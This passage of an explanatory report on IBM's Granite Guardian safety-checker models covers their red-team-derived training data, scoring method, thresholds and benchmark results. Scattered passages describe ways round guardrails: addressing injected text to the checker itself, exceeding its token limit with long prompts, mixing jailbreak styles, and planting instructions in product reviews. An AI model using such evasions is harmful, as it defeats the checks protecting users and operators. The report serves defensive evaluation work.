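IBM has used this phrase for every main version of Guardian. IBM's *Granite guardian models* uses it for version 3.3, for example, and IBM Research repeats it for 4.1. An IBM product page goes slightly further, saying that the synthetic data for 4.1 is "from" internal red-teaming. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* specifies that the synthetic data included examples generated during red-teaming exercises on older Granite models.

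The 2024 paper supports the claim for part of the data. IBM's researchers attacked Granite and used the results to train Guardian. They also took seed examples and rewriting strategies from their colleagues' research on attacks. The claim fits the rest of the data less well. The labelled prompts from HH-RLHF came from Anthropic, the harmless look-alikes were modelled on an academic test set, and the document examples had nothing to do with red teaming.

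The paper describes attacks that researchers ran to produce training data. A customer might also take the phrase to mean that IBM's testers tell the Guardian team about weaknesses they find in a new Granite release. This may happen, but the paper does not mention findings from the tests IBM runs before releasing a language model.

The paper gives outsiders a lot to work with, including the harm taxonomy, the annotators' instructions and the templates for generating prompts. Someone with enough computing power could make a similar dataset. But Padhi and colleagues leave out several facts that would show how much red teaming contributed:

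- the number of jailbreak examples
- the raw attacks and how often each method succeeded
- the versions of Granite that they attacked with TAP and GCG
- the share of attacks that people found, as opposed to software

The conference version's training data was balanced across risk categories, so jailbreaks were probably not a tiny share of it. Without totals, though, the number of jailbreak examples could be several hundred or tens of thousands.

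IBM has good reason to withhold some of the raw attacks, because they might still work on other models. Publishing counts and success rates would be much less risky. For each data source, IBM could publish the number of examples, the share it labelled as risky, and whether people or software assigned the labels.

### Data for later versions

IBM has published much less about the data for later versions. In version 3.1, it added a check for faulty function calls, in which an agent uses the wrong tool or gives a tool the wrong information, but the model card still describes the additional synthetic data as covering only hallucinations and jailbreaks.

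According to IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B*, the developers made version 3.2 by removing about 30 percent of version 3.1's parameters in stages, then retraining the smaller model on the same data to recover lost performance. They also added synthetic data for risks in conversations. The new criteria covered chatbots that go along with harmful requests and chatbots that avoid questions without giving a good reason. The added data partly filled the gap the researchers had left when they kept only the opening messages from HH-RLHF.

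IBM's documentation, which uses version 3.3 for its examples, lists four uses of the additional synthetic data: document-based answers, jailbreaks, conversations and function calls. It gives no quantities.

The training data paragraph for Guardian 4.1 is almost the same as for 3.1, although IBM Research published it about 16 months after the original paper. It again lists HH-RLHF prompts, responses from Granite and Mixtral, annotators at DataForce, and extra synthetic data for hallucinations and jailbreaks. The paragraph is probably incomplete. Guardian 4.1 is much better than 3.3 at applying criteria that customers write, and IBM Research attributes this to training, but the paragraph doesn't describe any data for that purpose. It also doesn't mention new attacks or reports from the HackerOne bounty, which IBM had announced about half a year earlier.

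## How Granite Guardian reaches a verdict

Granite Guardian takes a text and the definition of a risk, and outputs "yes" if the risk is present or "no" if it isn't. Software can also calculate the probability of that risk from the model's output, so a customer can choose how cautious to be.

### What the model reads

Padhi and colleagues gave the first Guardian a template with four parts:

1. **Role:** an instruction to act as a safety agent and examine either the user's message or the assistant's.
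2. **Text:** the message, reply or documents, each with a label, between two markers.
3. **Risk definition:** a description of what to look for, between two more markers.
4. **Question:** whether the text is harmful under that definition, with an instruction to answer only "Yes" or "No".

Guardian reads both the customer's message and the reply when it checks the reply for harm. "Use the whole bottle" is good advice if a customer of the garden shop asked about plant food, but dangerous if they asked about sleeping pills. Guardian reads the reply and the documents when it checks groundedness.

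Each run covers one criterion. If the shop checks every message for harm and jailbreaking, and every reply for harm, groundedness and relevance, it needs five runs for each exchange. If it doesn't name a criterion, the software for Granite Guardian 3.1 checks only for general harm, so an invented returns policy would probably pass.

Version 4.1 instead puts the conversation first and the instructions in a final message, which contains the instruction to act as a judge, the criterion and an explanation of when to answer yes. In both layouts, Guardian receives its instructions and the text it is judging as one stream, as the chatbot does. An attacker could therefore address part of a message to Guardian itself.

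Long prompts can also cause trouble. IBM Research's sample code for Granite Guardian 4.1 limits the model to 8,192 tokens, while the language models in IBM's *Granite 4.2* accept about 128,000. A developer who copied this limit when guarding one of those models would have a chatbot that accepts much longer messages than its guardrail does. Because many attacks are long, Rawat and colleagues recommend that a guardrail handle prompts at least as long as the model behind it can, and suggest checking long prompts in overlapping pieces if necessary.

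### The built-in criteria

Over its first three versions, Guardian gained these criteria:

| Text under examination | Criteria | First version |
|---|---|---|
| Message or reply | General harm, social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence | 3.0 |
| Message | Jailbreaking | 3.0 |
| Retrieved documents | Context relevance | 3.0 |
| Reply based on documents | Groundedness, answer relevance | 3.0 |
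| Tool call | Function-calling hallucination | 3.1 |
| Conversation | Harm engagement, evasiveness | 3.2 |

The three document criteria detect different faults. Context relevance measures whether the retrieved documents relate to the question. In IBM's example of an ungrounded reply, a passage gives both the filmmaker Jonas Mekas's date of birth and the date he first showed a film, and the reply confuses the two. In the example for answer relevance, someone asks which month the Australian football season originally began in, and the reply gives the month it begins in now.

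The tool-call check compares an agent's request with the tool's description. In IBM's example, a user asks for 15 comments on a video. The agent chooses the right tool and supplies the correct ID for the video, but labels it "video_id" instead of "aweme_id", the name the tool requires. Guardian outputs "yes", meaning it has found an error. It would also output "yes" if the agent called a tool that did not exist.

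IBM's lists usually summarise a criterion in a few words, but the model uses a longer definition. For example, IBM's documentation summarises profanity as offensive language or insults, whereas the full definition for 4.1 focuses on swearing and crude expressions and typically excludes slurs against particular groups. So a shop that relied on the profanity check alone could miss some abuse of its staff.

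The 4.1 model card lists ten criteria. Harm engagement and evasiveness are not among them, and sexual content appears only in a later section on the model's scope. A customer who relied on any of these three in version 3.3 should retest them before upgrading.

### Why IBM started with the instruction-following version

Padhi and colleagues tried building Guardian from both the base version of Granite 3.0 and the instruct version, which IBM had further trained to follow instructions. The instruct version worked better.

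IBM's researchers suggest that safety training was the reason. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests has already learned to tell them from harmless ones, so it needs less change to become a detector. This is plausible, but the instruct version's ability to follow instructions could also explain the result, because Guardian's template is an instruction that requires an answer in a fixed format. IBM could test which explanation is right by fine-tuning a version of Granite that had learned to follow instructions without any safety training.

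For training, the researchers put the completed template in place of the user's message and the correct "Yes" or "No" in place of the assistant's reply. They adjusted the model in small steps, with a learning rate of one millionth, over at most seven passes through the data. They kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

### From word probabilities to a score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token before producing one. Guardian's first token is supposed to be "Yes" or "No", so the probabilities at that point show how strongly the model leans towards each.

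The same answer can have several tokens, such as "Yes" and "yes". Padhi and colleagues take the 20 most likely tokens and add up the probabilities of all the versions of "yes" to get Y, then do the same for "no" to get N. The probability of risk is

P(risk) = Y / (Y + N).

The paper writes this differently, by taking the logarithms of Y and N and applying a function called softmax, but the result is the same:

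e^(ln Y) / (e^(ln Y) + e^(ln N)) = Y / (Y + N).

Suppose the shop's chatbot receives the student's message about homework, and Guardian gives these probabilities for its first token:

| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| "yes" | 0.10 |
| "No" | 0.20 |
| "no" | 0.05 |
| All others | 0.05 |

Y is 0.70 and N is 0.25, so the probability of risk is 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74. The formula leaves out the remaining 0.05 because it belongs to tokens that mean neither yes nor no.

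Adding up the variants can change a verdict. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.40, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.25, a formula that used only the two capitalised tokens would give 0.40 / 0.70, or 0.57. IBM's formula gives 0.40 / 0.95, or 0.42. The printed answer would still be "Yes", because IBM takes it from the model's first generated token, and "Yes" is the most likely. A customer who reads the printed answer would flag this message, while one who uses the score with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through.

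The paper and IBM's code also differ slightly in which tokens they count. In the paper, any token that contains "yes" or "no" counts, which would include "not" and "know". The code for 3.1 counts only tokens that match one of the two words, ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces. This should seldom matter, since a model trained to answer yes or no will give words like "know" very little probability.

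### How a threshold changes the decision

A customer can flag everything above a chosen score. The scores in this table are invented:

| Message to the shop | Score | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill slugs? | 0.08 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Pretend to be a talking sunflower | 0.42 | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| Student claims the shop has cancelled its instructions | 0.74 | Flag | Flag | Pass |
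| Well-known jailbreak | 0.97 | Flag | Flag | Flag |

The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed attack does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, the shop should flag a message when P × M is greater than (1 − P) × F, where P is the probability that the message is an attack. This gives a threshold of F / (F + M). If a missed attack is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1.

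This calculation requires each score to match the probability that a message is risky, so that about 74 percent of messages scoring 0.74 are risky. Guardian's scores may not do this. They will tend to be too high if attacks were more common in its training data than they are among the shop's messages. A more reliable method is to run Guardian on a few hundred of the shop's messages, have staff label them, and count the mistakes at each threshold.

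IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* offers a rough guide instead. Scores from 0 to 0.3 are safe, scores from 0.4 to 0.7 may need a person's review, and the shop should flag or restrict anything from 0.8 to 1. The student's message scored 0.74, which falls between the second and third bands. The formula measures how strongly the model favours "yes", although IBM says the score indicates severity, so Guardian could give a mild swear word 0.99 for profanity and an ambiguous question about poison 0.50 for harm.

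The threshold matters less when most scores are extreme. The three examples in the 3.1 card score 0.995, 0.997 and 0.990, so any threshold in the table would flag them. But IBM chose these examples to demonstrate the tool, and all three contain clear faults. Disguised attacks and innocent role-play are more likely to produce scores in the middle.

### From profanity filters to Guardian 4.1

IBM had content filters before Guardian. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (2024) describes detectors based on BERT, the type of small language model that Rawat and colleagues also trained to catch attacks. IBM made most of these detectors by training standard BERT models on examples labelled for hate, abuse and profanity.

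For English, IBM also made a much smaller detector with four layers. IBM first trained a small general-purpose model to imitate a larger one (knowledge distillation), then trained it to recognise hateful and abusive text. Its published dimensions imply about 38 million parameters, assuming the standard vocabulary for its type, so it is almost certainly the 38-million-parameter model that IBM now offers in the Guardian family. Red Hat's *Granite-Guardian-HAP-125m* describes a 12-layer version.

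These detectors are fast, but their task is fixed. The shop cannot make one detect jailbreaks by giving it a definition of jailbreaking. Guardian's main advance was to make the definition part of the input.

The release months in the table come from LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*.

| Version | Release | Main change | What the model prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | October 2024 | Ten criteria in one model | "Yes" or "No" |
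| 3.1 | December 2024 | Check for faulty tool calls | "Yes" or "No" |
| 3.2 | February 2025 | Smaller model, conversation checks | "Yes" or "No" and a confidence level |
| 3.3 | August 2025 | Optional reasoning | Optional reasoning, then "yes" or "no" |
| 4.1 | April 2026 | Better handling of customers' own criteria | Optional reasoning, then "yes" or "no" |

Version 3.2 is faster and cheaper to run because it has about 30 percent fewer parameters. IBM also had the model state its confidence in words, such as "High", after the answer. IBM (2025) presented this as a way to acknowledge ambiguity. A stated level is easier to use than a list of token probabilities, but it is less precise, and the model could generate the wrong level. IBM refers customers who want to set their own threshold to a separate guide on token probabilities.

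There is also a smaller 3.2 model with about 3 billion parameters, but only about 800 million are active for each token. k33g used it for the October 2026 tutorial, six months after 4.1 came out. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* lists only one size, 8 billion parameters, so a developer with a modest computer has a reason to stay with the older version.

Version 3.3 can write out its reasoning before it answers. In IBM's example, a reply confused the date when the filmmaker Jonas Mekas first showed a film with his date of birth. Guardian quoted the relevant sentences, explained the contradiction and identified the wrong date. This could help the shop's staff correct a reply, since a bare "yes" would not show which sentence was wrong. But IBM warns that the reasoning may contain unsafe content and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

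Reasoning is also slow. The 3.1 sample code lets the model write up to 20 tokens, while the 4.1 code allows 2,048. Reasoning made little difference to accuracy in IBM's tests of 4.1, so the shop would do better to leave it off for live chats and use it when staff review flagged messages.

Version 4.1 is still current. According to eesel AI's *IBM Granite 4.2*, the cards for the newer language models refer customers to it.

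### The formula in the current version

The 2024 formula works only if the first token is "Yes" or "No". In 3.3 and 4.1, the answer comes later, inside a pair of score tags. Even with reasoning turned off, the model first prints an empty reasoning section. Applying the old code to the first token would give a meaningless result, because the code would compare two words that the model was not about to write.

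The formula still makes sense just after the opening score tag, where the model chooses between "yes" and "no". The example code in IBM's documentation for 3.3 seems intended for this calculation. It requests the 20 most likely tokens and defines the two answers in lower case, but it never uses either and returns only the word between the tags. The 4.1 code doesn't request token probabilities. Anyone who copies either example gets a yes or no, with no threshold to adjust.

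Other parts of IBM's software still provide a score. In *safety guardrails*, a documentation page for IBM's open-source library Mellea, a Guardian check for jailbreaking returns 0.9997 and blocks the message because the score is at least 0.5. IBM also used Guardian 4.1 to choose the best of several answers to the same question, probably with a finer score, since plain yes-or-no verdicts would often tie.

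The probability is much less useful with reasoning turned on. Once the model has written that the message is a jailbreak, it is almost certain to write "yes" next, even if it could easily have reached the opposite conclusion. The score then measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, not how sure the model was at the start. To measure uncertainty, the shop could run the check ten times with some randomness and count the answers, so seven yeses would give 0.7. This takes ten times as much computation, and the shop would have to turn the randomness on, because it is off in IBM's examples.

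### Criteria that customers write

Guardian has accepted new definitions since the first version, but version 4.1 follows them much better. Customers can give it rules unrelated to safety, such as a three-sentence limit. In one of IBM's examples, the criterion is that every line of a poem starts with a capital letter. The last line does not, so Guardian outputs "no".

In this example, "no" means that something is wrong, whereas for the built-in risks "yes" does. Guardian only reports whether the text meets the criterion, so the software around it has to be set up to treat the right answer as bad. In *GraniteGuardian*, the documentation for a tool that runs the model, Mozilla.ai asks developers to write criteria that describe violations, because the tool treats every "yes" as a violation. If the shop wrote "the reply is polite", the tool would reject polite replies and accept rude ones.

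The shop must also specify which text to judge. The standard instruction in the 4.1 card refers to the assistant's latest text. Mellea has alternatives for the user's message, the last turn of the conversation and a tool call, and developers can also write their own.

With these options, the shop could look for the instruction hidden in a fertiliser review by submitting each review to Guardian before its chatbot reads it. The review would be the text to judge, and the criterion would be "the text contains instructions addressed to an AI system". Guardian would have to distinguish such instructions from ordinary advice to other gardeners, such as "buy this one". The shop could test whether it does so on a hundred real reviews and some with planted instructions.

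Other criteria need more information. Guardian can detect that a reply promises a discount, but it can't check whether the shop offers that discount unless it also receives the list of current offers. IBM says customers' own criteria require testing.

### Adapters for narrower tasks

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves on a particular task. IBM uses a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A customer can keep one large model in memory and switch adapters on when needed, which takes much less memory than running a separate model for each task.

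IBM's *Granite Guardian Library* contains four adapters for the small language model Granite 4.0 Micro:

- **Guardian Core** checks for most of the same risks as the main Guardian.
- **Factuality detection** looks for conflicts between a reply and its sources, including cases where the sources disagree with each other.
- **Factuality correction** rewrites a reply that contains factual errors.
- **Policy guardrails** decides whether a situation complies with a written policy, and can also answer "Ambiguous".

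The policy adapter's third answer is useful because many policies leave room for interpretation. If the garden shop's policy allows returns of "healthy plants", a person may need to decide whether a plant with one yellow leaf qualifies, but the main Guardian would have to answer yes or no.

IBM had earlier made correction adapters for Guardian 3.2. One rewrites a harmful reply after Guardian flags it. Another, described in IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B Factuality Correction LoRA*, corrects factual errors using a trusted document. The shop could then send a corrected reply instead of a refusal, but it should check the new reply too.

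IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes adapters as part of a broader plan to assemble AI systems from specialised components. They would suit an organisation that already runs a Granite model and has little spare memory. But the chatbot and its checker would then share most of their parameters, so they may be even more likely to fail on the same attacks.

### The dispute over one general guardrail

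In *Attack Atlas*, Rawat and colleagues call a one-size-fits-all guardrail for adversarial prompts "far-fetched". A small model with about 100 million parameters can detect some attacks, but others have such complex meanings that only a larger model can detect them. A month after the paper appeared, IBM released one model for all ten criteria.

Guardian's jailbreaking criterion is in tension with the paper by Rawat and colleagues because it has one definition for all five styles of attack. Covering many risks does not itself contradict the paper, which is about attacks, since profanity or an ungrounded answer need not involve one.

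Granite Guardian has a separate definition for each risk, so a customer can check for jailbreaking without also checking for violence. A customer could also write a definition for one style of attack, such as encoded text. But Guardian uses the same parameters with every definition, so a definition that mentions a particular code will not necessarily help if Guardian cannot read that code.

The shop could also set a different threshold for each criterion, so that it is strict about jailbreaking and lenient about profanity. It could not be strict about encoded requests and lenient about role-play, because the jailbreaking score covers both. If the talking sunflower and an encoded attack both scored 0.42, any threshold would flag both or neither.

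Adapters are a better answer in principle, since IBM could train one for each style. IBM's *Granite 3.2 8B Instruct* describes an adapter for detecting jailbreaks and prompt injections, which the main Guardian's criteria do not list separately. However, the adapter is experimental, IBM promises neither continued support nor a level of performance for it, and it still covers all styles together. Guardian Core again combines jailbreaking with other risks.

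The 38-million-parameter model takes less compute to check for abuse, but it does little against attacks, because a politely worded jailbreak contains no hateful or profane language.

There are also good arguments for a general detector. Attackers can combine styles, and a prompt that mixes role-play with mild encoding might get past a detector specialized for either one. Using several specialized detectors would also produce more false alarms. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless messages, and their mistakes were independent, together they would flag almost 10 percent (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). A small company may be unable to maintain five detectors.

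IBM's reply therefore works well for different risks but only partly for different attacks. Rawat and colleagues expected companies to combine guardrails with other filters, which is a sensible way to use Guardian. The shop could limit message length, block suspicious web addresses with a simple rule, and use Guardian for role-play and persuasion, where the meaning of the message matters most. To find out whether it also needed a specialist, the shop would have to measure how many attacks of each style Guardian missed.

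## How well Granite Guardian detects risks

Guardian 4.1 detects harmful text about as well as earlier versions but applies customers' own rules much better. Independent researchers have mostly tested older versions. In their tests, Guardian did well on familiar public data but raised many false alarms on unusual text.

### Harm and jailbreaks

IBM Research tested version 4.1 on public sets of prompts and replies labelled as harmful or harmless. With reasoning off, its aggregate F1 was 0.79, down from 0.81 for version 3.3.

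| Test set (F1) | 3.1 8B | 3.3 8B | 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| BeaverTails | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| ToxicChat | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| XSTest, harmful replies | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| XSTest, refusals | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
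| XSTest, refusals of harmful requests | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Aggregate | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

IBM Research compares 4.1 only with older Guardians here, so these scores can't support its claim that the model outperforms other open-source models.

The steady rise on ToxicChat is encouraging because the set consists of real messages people sent to a public chatbot, so it probably resembles the garden shop's traffic more than the other sets do.

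The HarmBench score is worse than it looks. The version that Padhi and colleagues used in 2024 had 239 prompts, all of them harmful. A detector cannot raise a false alarm on such a set, so its precision is 1 and F1 depends only on recall, R:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R).

If IBM still uses the same prompts, an F1 of 0.78 means a recall of about 0.64, so Guardian 4.1 missed more than a third of the prompts. Many of those it missed may be requests for copyrighted text, which HarmBench includes but Guardian has no criterion for. Older versions missed about a third, so Guardian's harm check alone is unlikely to explain the 0.03 percent jailbreak rate IBM advertises on HarmBench.

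The XSTest refusal score of 0.44, by contrast, understates how well Granite Guardian detects harm. This set labels every compliant reply harmful, even when the request was harmless. Judging by the sizes Padhi and colleagues give, only 103 of the 271 "harmful" replies comply with a harmful request. A detector that flagged exactly those 103 would have an F1 of only 0.55.

IBM Research gives no separate jailbreak score for 4.1, and the first Guardian's perfect recall on ToxicChat's jailbreaks came without a false positive rate.

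### Groundedness and tool calls

IBM Research tested groundedness detection on LM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets for checking whether a document supports a statement. Guardian 4.1 had an average balanced accuracy of 0.760 with reasoning off, almost the same as version 3.3 (0.761) and better than 3.1 (0.709).

The scores behind the average vary widely between datasets. Version 4.1 scored 0.889 on its best dataset, but only 0.598 on summaries of CNN news articles, where 3.3 had scored 0.669. An average of 0.76 could also mean that Guardian catches 76 percent of unsupported replies and passes 76 percent of supported ones, or that it catches 92 percent of unsupported replies and passes only 60 percent of supported ones.

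IBM says Guardian was in the top three on the public leaderboard for this test, which it calls LLM-AggreFact, from the start until 2 October 2025. Version 4.1 came out after that and scores about the same as 3.3, so its rank now depends mainly on how much competitors have improved.

IBM made the smaller Guardian 3.2 by removing layers from the 8-billion-parameter model. F1 for harm fell from 0.79 to 0.78, and balanced accuracy for groundedness fell from 0.709 to 0.665. IBM Research wrote that the change made the model 1.4 times as fast without any loss of accuracy, which is nearly true for harm but not for groundedness.

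Tool-call checks have improved more steadily. On FC Reward Bench, which tests whether a model can detect faulty function calls, balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 in version 3.1 to 0.74 in 3.3 and 0.79 in 4.1. This is still low for an agent that makes many calls. If Guardian correctly passes 79 percent of valid calls and its errors are independent, an agent that makes ten valid calls has a 91 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.91). The shop might therefore use the check only before calls that are hard to undo, such as refunds.

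### Rules that customers write

IBM Research used two tests to measure how well Guardian applies customers' own criteria. In multi-constraint IFEval, a reply has to follow several rules that a program could check, such as ending with a particular word. In InfoBench, the detector answers narrow questions about a reply, such as whether it is a list of places. All these scores are balanced accuracy with reasoning off:

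| Test | Guardian 3.3 8B | Granite 4.1 8B with a prompt | Guardian 4.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, multi-constraint | 0.458 | 0.569 | 0.844 |
| InfoBench, labels from GPT-4 | 0.585 | 0.656 | 0.726 |
| InfoBench, labels from people | 0.535 | 0.602 | 0.706 |

Version 3.3 did worse than random guessing on IFEval. It may have confused the answers, since "yes" means there is a problem when it checks for a built-in risk, but means the reply follows the rule in this test. Reasoning lowered its score further, to 0.404.

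The ordinary Granite 4.1 8B is therefore a fairer baseline. Compared with that model, Guardian's extra training added 0.275 on IFEval, but only 0.07 and 0.10 on InfoBench. The biggest gain is on rules that the garden shop could check more reliably with a few lines of code. Checking a rule like "the reply does not promise a delivery date" requires understanding what the reply means, so the InfoBench scores are a better guide to how well Guardian would apply it.

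Guardian 4.1 scored 70.29 overall at picking the best of several answers to problems in mathematics, coding and following instructions. The best of four competing models, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 68.67. A model that always picked a correct answer when there was one would have scored 81.54. These results show that Guardian can judge quality as well as risk, though its lead is small.

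### The first Guardian's results in 2024

Padhi and colleagues compared the first Guardian with Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. They pooled ten test sets, with about 11,300 prompts and replies in total, and asked Guardian only whether each was harmful in general.

| Model | AUC | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Guardian 3.0 2B | 0.782 | 0.674 | 0.747 | 0.614 |
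| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 0.723 | 0.627 | 0.852 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.710 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 0.438 | 0.295 | 0.849 |

The larger Guardian had the highest AUC and F1 of the nine models compared. It caught more harmful items than either Llama Guard model in the table, but a larger share of its flags were wrong. A customer who cared more about avoiding false alarms might reasonably have preferred Llama Guard at these settings.

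For groundedness, the larger Guardian had an average AUC of 0.854 on nine datasets from the TRUE benchmark. It came second to MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model built only for this task, which scored 0.873. This is a good result for a model that also checks for violence and profanity. But another specialist, WeCheck, scored 0.850 with only 0.4 billion parameters, so users who need only a groundedness check could get almost the same score from a much smaller model.

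The datasets in TRUE contain summaries, dialogue and paraphrases. None contains customer questions answered from a company's documents, which is what most businesses would use this check on.

### Why the 2024 comparison favoured Guardian

ShieldGemma judges text against a policy the user supplies. Padhi and colleagues gave it only the policy on dangerous content, although the test sets also contained hate, harassment and sexual material. This helps explain why ShieldGemma caught fewer than 30 percent of harmful items. A fairer test would have run ShieldGemma with each of its policies and counted an item as flagged if it violated any of them.

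The test data also overlaps with Guardian's training data, which includes prompts from HH-RLHF. AegisSafetyTest and some of the BeaverTails prompts come from HH-RLHF too, and SafeRLHF reuses BeaverTails prompts. These three sets made up almost half of the pooled test items and nearly two-thirds of the harmful ones.

The larger Guardian did best on exactly these sets. The table compares it with the best score from any Llama Guard or ShieldGemma model:

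| Test set | Related to HH-RLHF | Guardian 3.0 8B AUC | Best competitor's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AegisSafetyTest | Yes | 0.924 | 0.860 |
| BeaverTails | Partly | 0.895 | 0.831 |
| SafeRLHF | Partly | 0.846 | 0.822 |
| ToxicChat | No | 0.940 | 0.955 |
| OpenAI moderation | No | 0.918 | 0.922 |

The smaller Guardian shows the same pattern in F1, scoring higher than every Llama Guard on the three related sets and lower than all of them on the other two.

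Given this overlap, Guardian may have learned the style of HH-RLHF prompts, or how annotators usually label them, without having seen the test items. Competitors may have had some of the same help. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) points out that the training data for most guardrail models derives from HH-RLHF. The test sets outside HH-RLHF are better evidence of how Guardian would handle a new company's messages, and on those it was about level with the best Llama Guard.

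### Why most flags can be false alarms

About 41 percent of the items in the pooled test were harmful, a far larger share than a real business would usually see. Padhi and colleagues report that the larger Guardian caught about 68 percent of harmful items and wrongly flagged about 10 percent of harmless ones. Suppose the garden shop receives 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. At these rates, the larger Guardian would catch 68 of the harmful messages and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 68 of the 1,058 flags, or about 6 percent, would be correct.

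In general, if a share p of messages is harmful, the share of flags that are right is

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For half the flags to be right at the rates above, about 13 percent of the shop's messages would have to be harmful.

The shop could set a stricter threshold on Guardian's probability score. Padhi and colleagues also measured recall at two lower false positive rates:

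| False positive rate | Harmful messages caught, of 100 | Harmless messages flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68 | 990 | 6% |
| 0.01 | 29 | 99 | 23% |
| 0.001 | 7 | 10 | 42% |

Cutting Guardian's false alarms by 90 percent would increase the number of harmful messages it misses from 32 to 71. At a false positive rate of 0.01, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 32 percent of harmful messages, slightly more than Guardian.

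The best setting depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the chatbot refused all of them, 990 customers with ordinary questions would get no answer. If staff reviewed all 1,058 at 30 seconds each, it would take almost nine hours. The shop could instead use the flags to decide which conversations to sample, since a flagged message would be about six times as likely to be harmful as a random one.

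The shop's false positive rate could be much lower than 0.1, because some test sets contain harmless text written to look harmful. Most questions about compost are easier to classify. In a test by Bassani and Sanchez, Guardian 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 1 of 100 ordinary safe prompts. If the shop's rate were also 1 percent and Guardian still caught 68 of the 100 harmful messages, 41 percent of its flags would be correct. The share of correct flags therefore depends heavily on the false positive rate for the shop's own messages.

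### GuardBench and the "six of the top 10" claim

*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) introduced a large benchmark for guardrail models. Bassani and Sanchez work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and have no stake in IBM's sales. The benchmark combines 40 datasets, and its public leaderboard ranks models by average F1 on English prompts, English replies, and prompts in German, French, Italian and Spanish. Each category contains more than 30,000 items.

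IBM Research announced in 2025 that Guardian models held six of the top ten places. That was still true in October 2025, when the top of GuardBench looked like this:

| Rank | Model | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guardian 3.1 8B | 86.4 |
| 2 | Guardian 3.0 8B | 85.5 |
| 3 | Guardian 3.2 5B | 84.8 |
| 4 | Guardian 3.1 2B | 84.3 |
| 5 | NVIDIA Aegis Defensive | 82.2 |
| 6 | Guardian 3.2 3B | 81.9 |
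| 7 | NVIDIA Aegis Permissive | 80.3 |
| 8 | Guardian 3.0 2B | 79.2 |
| 9 | Llama Guard 3 8B | 78.3 |
| 10 | Llama Guard 2 8B | 76.0 |

All six IBM models placed in the top ten, but the leaderboard had only 15 models, so a random order would put four of them there on average. Taking the first four places is much stronger evidence that they perform well. The result also partly supports IBM's 2024 comparison. Guardian again beat Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, although ShieldGemma was much closer than in IBM's own test.

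The leaderboard is out of date, however. It included neither Guardian 3.3, which IBM lists as a newer replacement for the first-place model, nor 4.1. It also lacked strong competitors such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. In March 2026, Hugging Face's *guardbench-leaderboard* page showed that the leaderboard's code hadn't changed for about eight months. Guardian led this independent ranking in 2025, but GuardBench doesn't show how 4.1 ranks today.

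### Other languages and specialised subjects

IBM trained Guardian only on English. On GuardBench, Guardian 3.1 8B scored 90.1 on English prompts and between 84.8 and 86.4 in the other four languages. Llama Guard 3 8B's score dropped by a similar amount, from 82.5 to between 76.7 and 78.0. The score of the smaller Guardian 3.2 3B dropped further, from 86.5 to 78.5 in German.

IBM Research credits these results to the multilingual language model Guardian is built on. This is plausible, since a model that already understands German can apply some of what it learned from English examples to German text. But all four languages are Western European and widely represented online, so the scores are weak evidence of how well Guardian works in Hindi or Swahili. A company whose customers write in those languages should test Guardian in them before relying on it.

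The *Poly-Guard* benchmark covers subjects that matter more to IBM's business customers. Its developers extracted more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including law, finance and human resources. They then used language models to write texts that break the rules and similar texts that follow them.

They ran 19 guardrails on the results and reported scores in 12 categories. One of the two Guardian models, with 3 and 5 billion parameters, had the highest F1 in seven of them:

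| Category | Best Guardian F1 | Best other F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| Human resources, service companies | 84.6 | 80.4 |
| Human resources, customer-facing companies | 81.6 | 75.6 |
| Law | 80.2 | 76.4 |
| Education | 80.0 | 77.9 |
| EU AI Act | 67.9 | 64.0 |
| Code generation | 64.0 | 63.5 |

Other detectors did better on data protection law, cybersecurity and all three kinds of social media. *Poly-Guard* suggests that IBM trained Guardian for the formal language of regulated businesses. The published training data gives this only limited support, because many of the labelled prompts came from informal conversations with a chatbot.

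The 5-billion-parameter Guardian ranked first in code generation even though it caught only 51 percent of the unsafe items. The smaller model also did better than the larger one in several fields. In law, for example, it caught 74 percent of unsafe items, while the larger one caught 51 percent. A customer should therefore test both sizes before paying to run the larger one.

### False alarms on misspelled text

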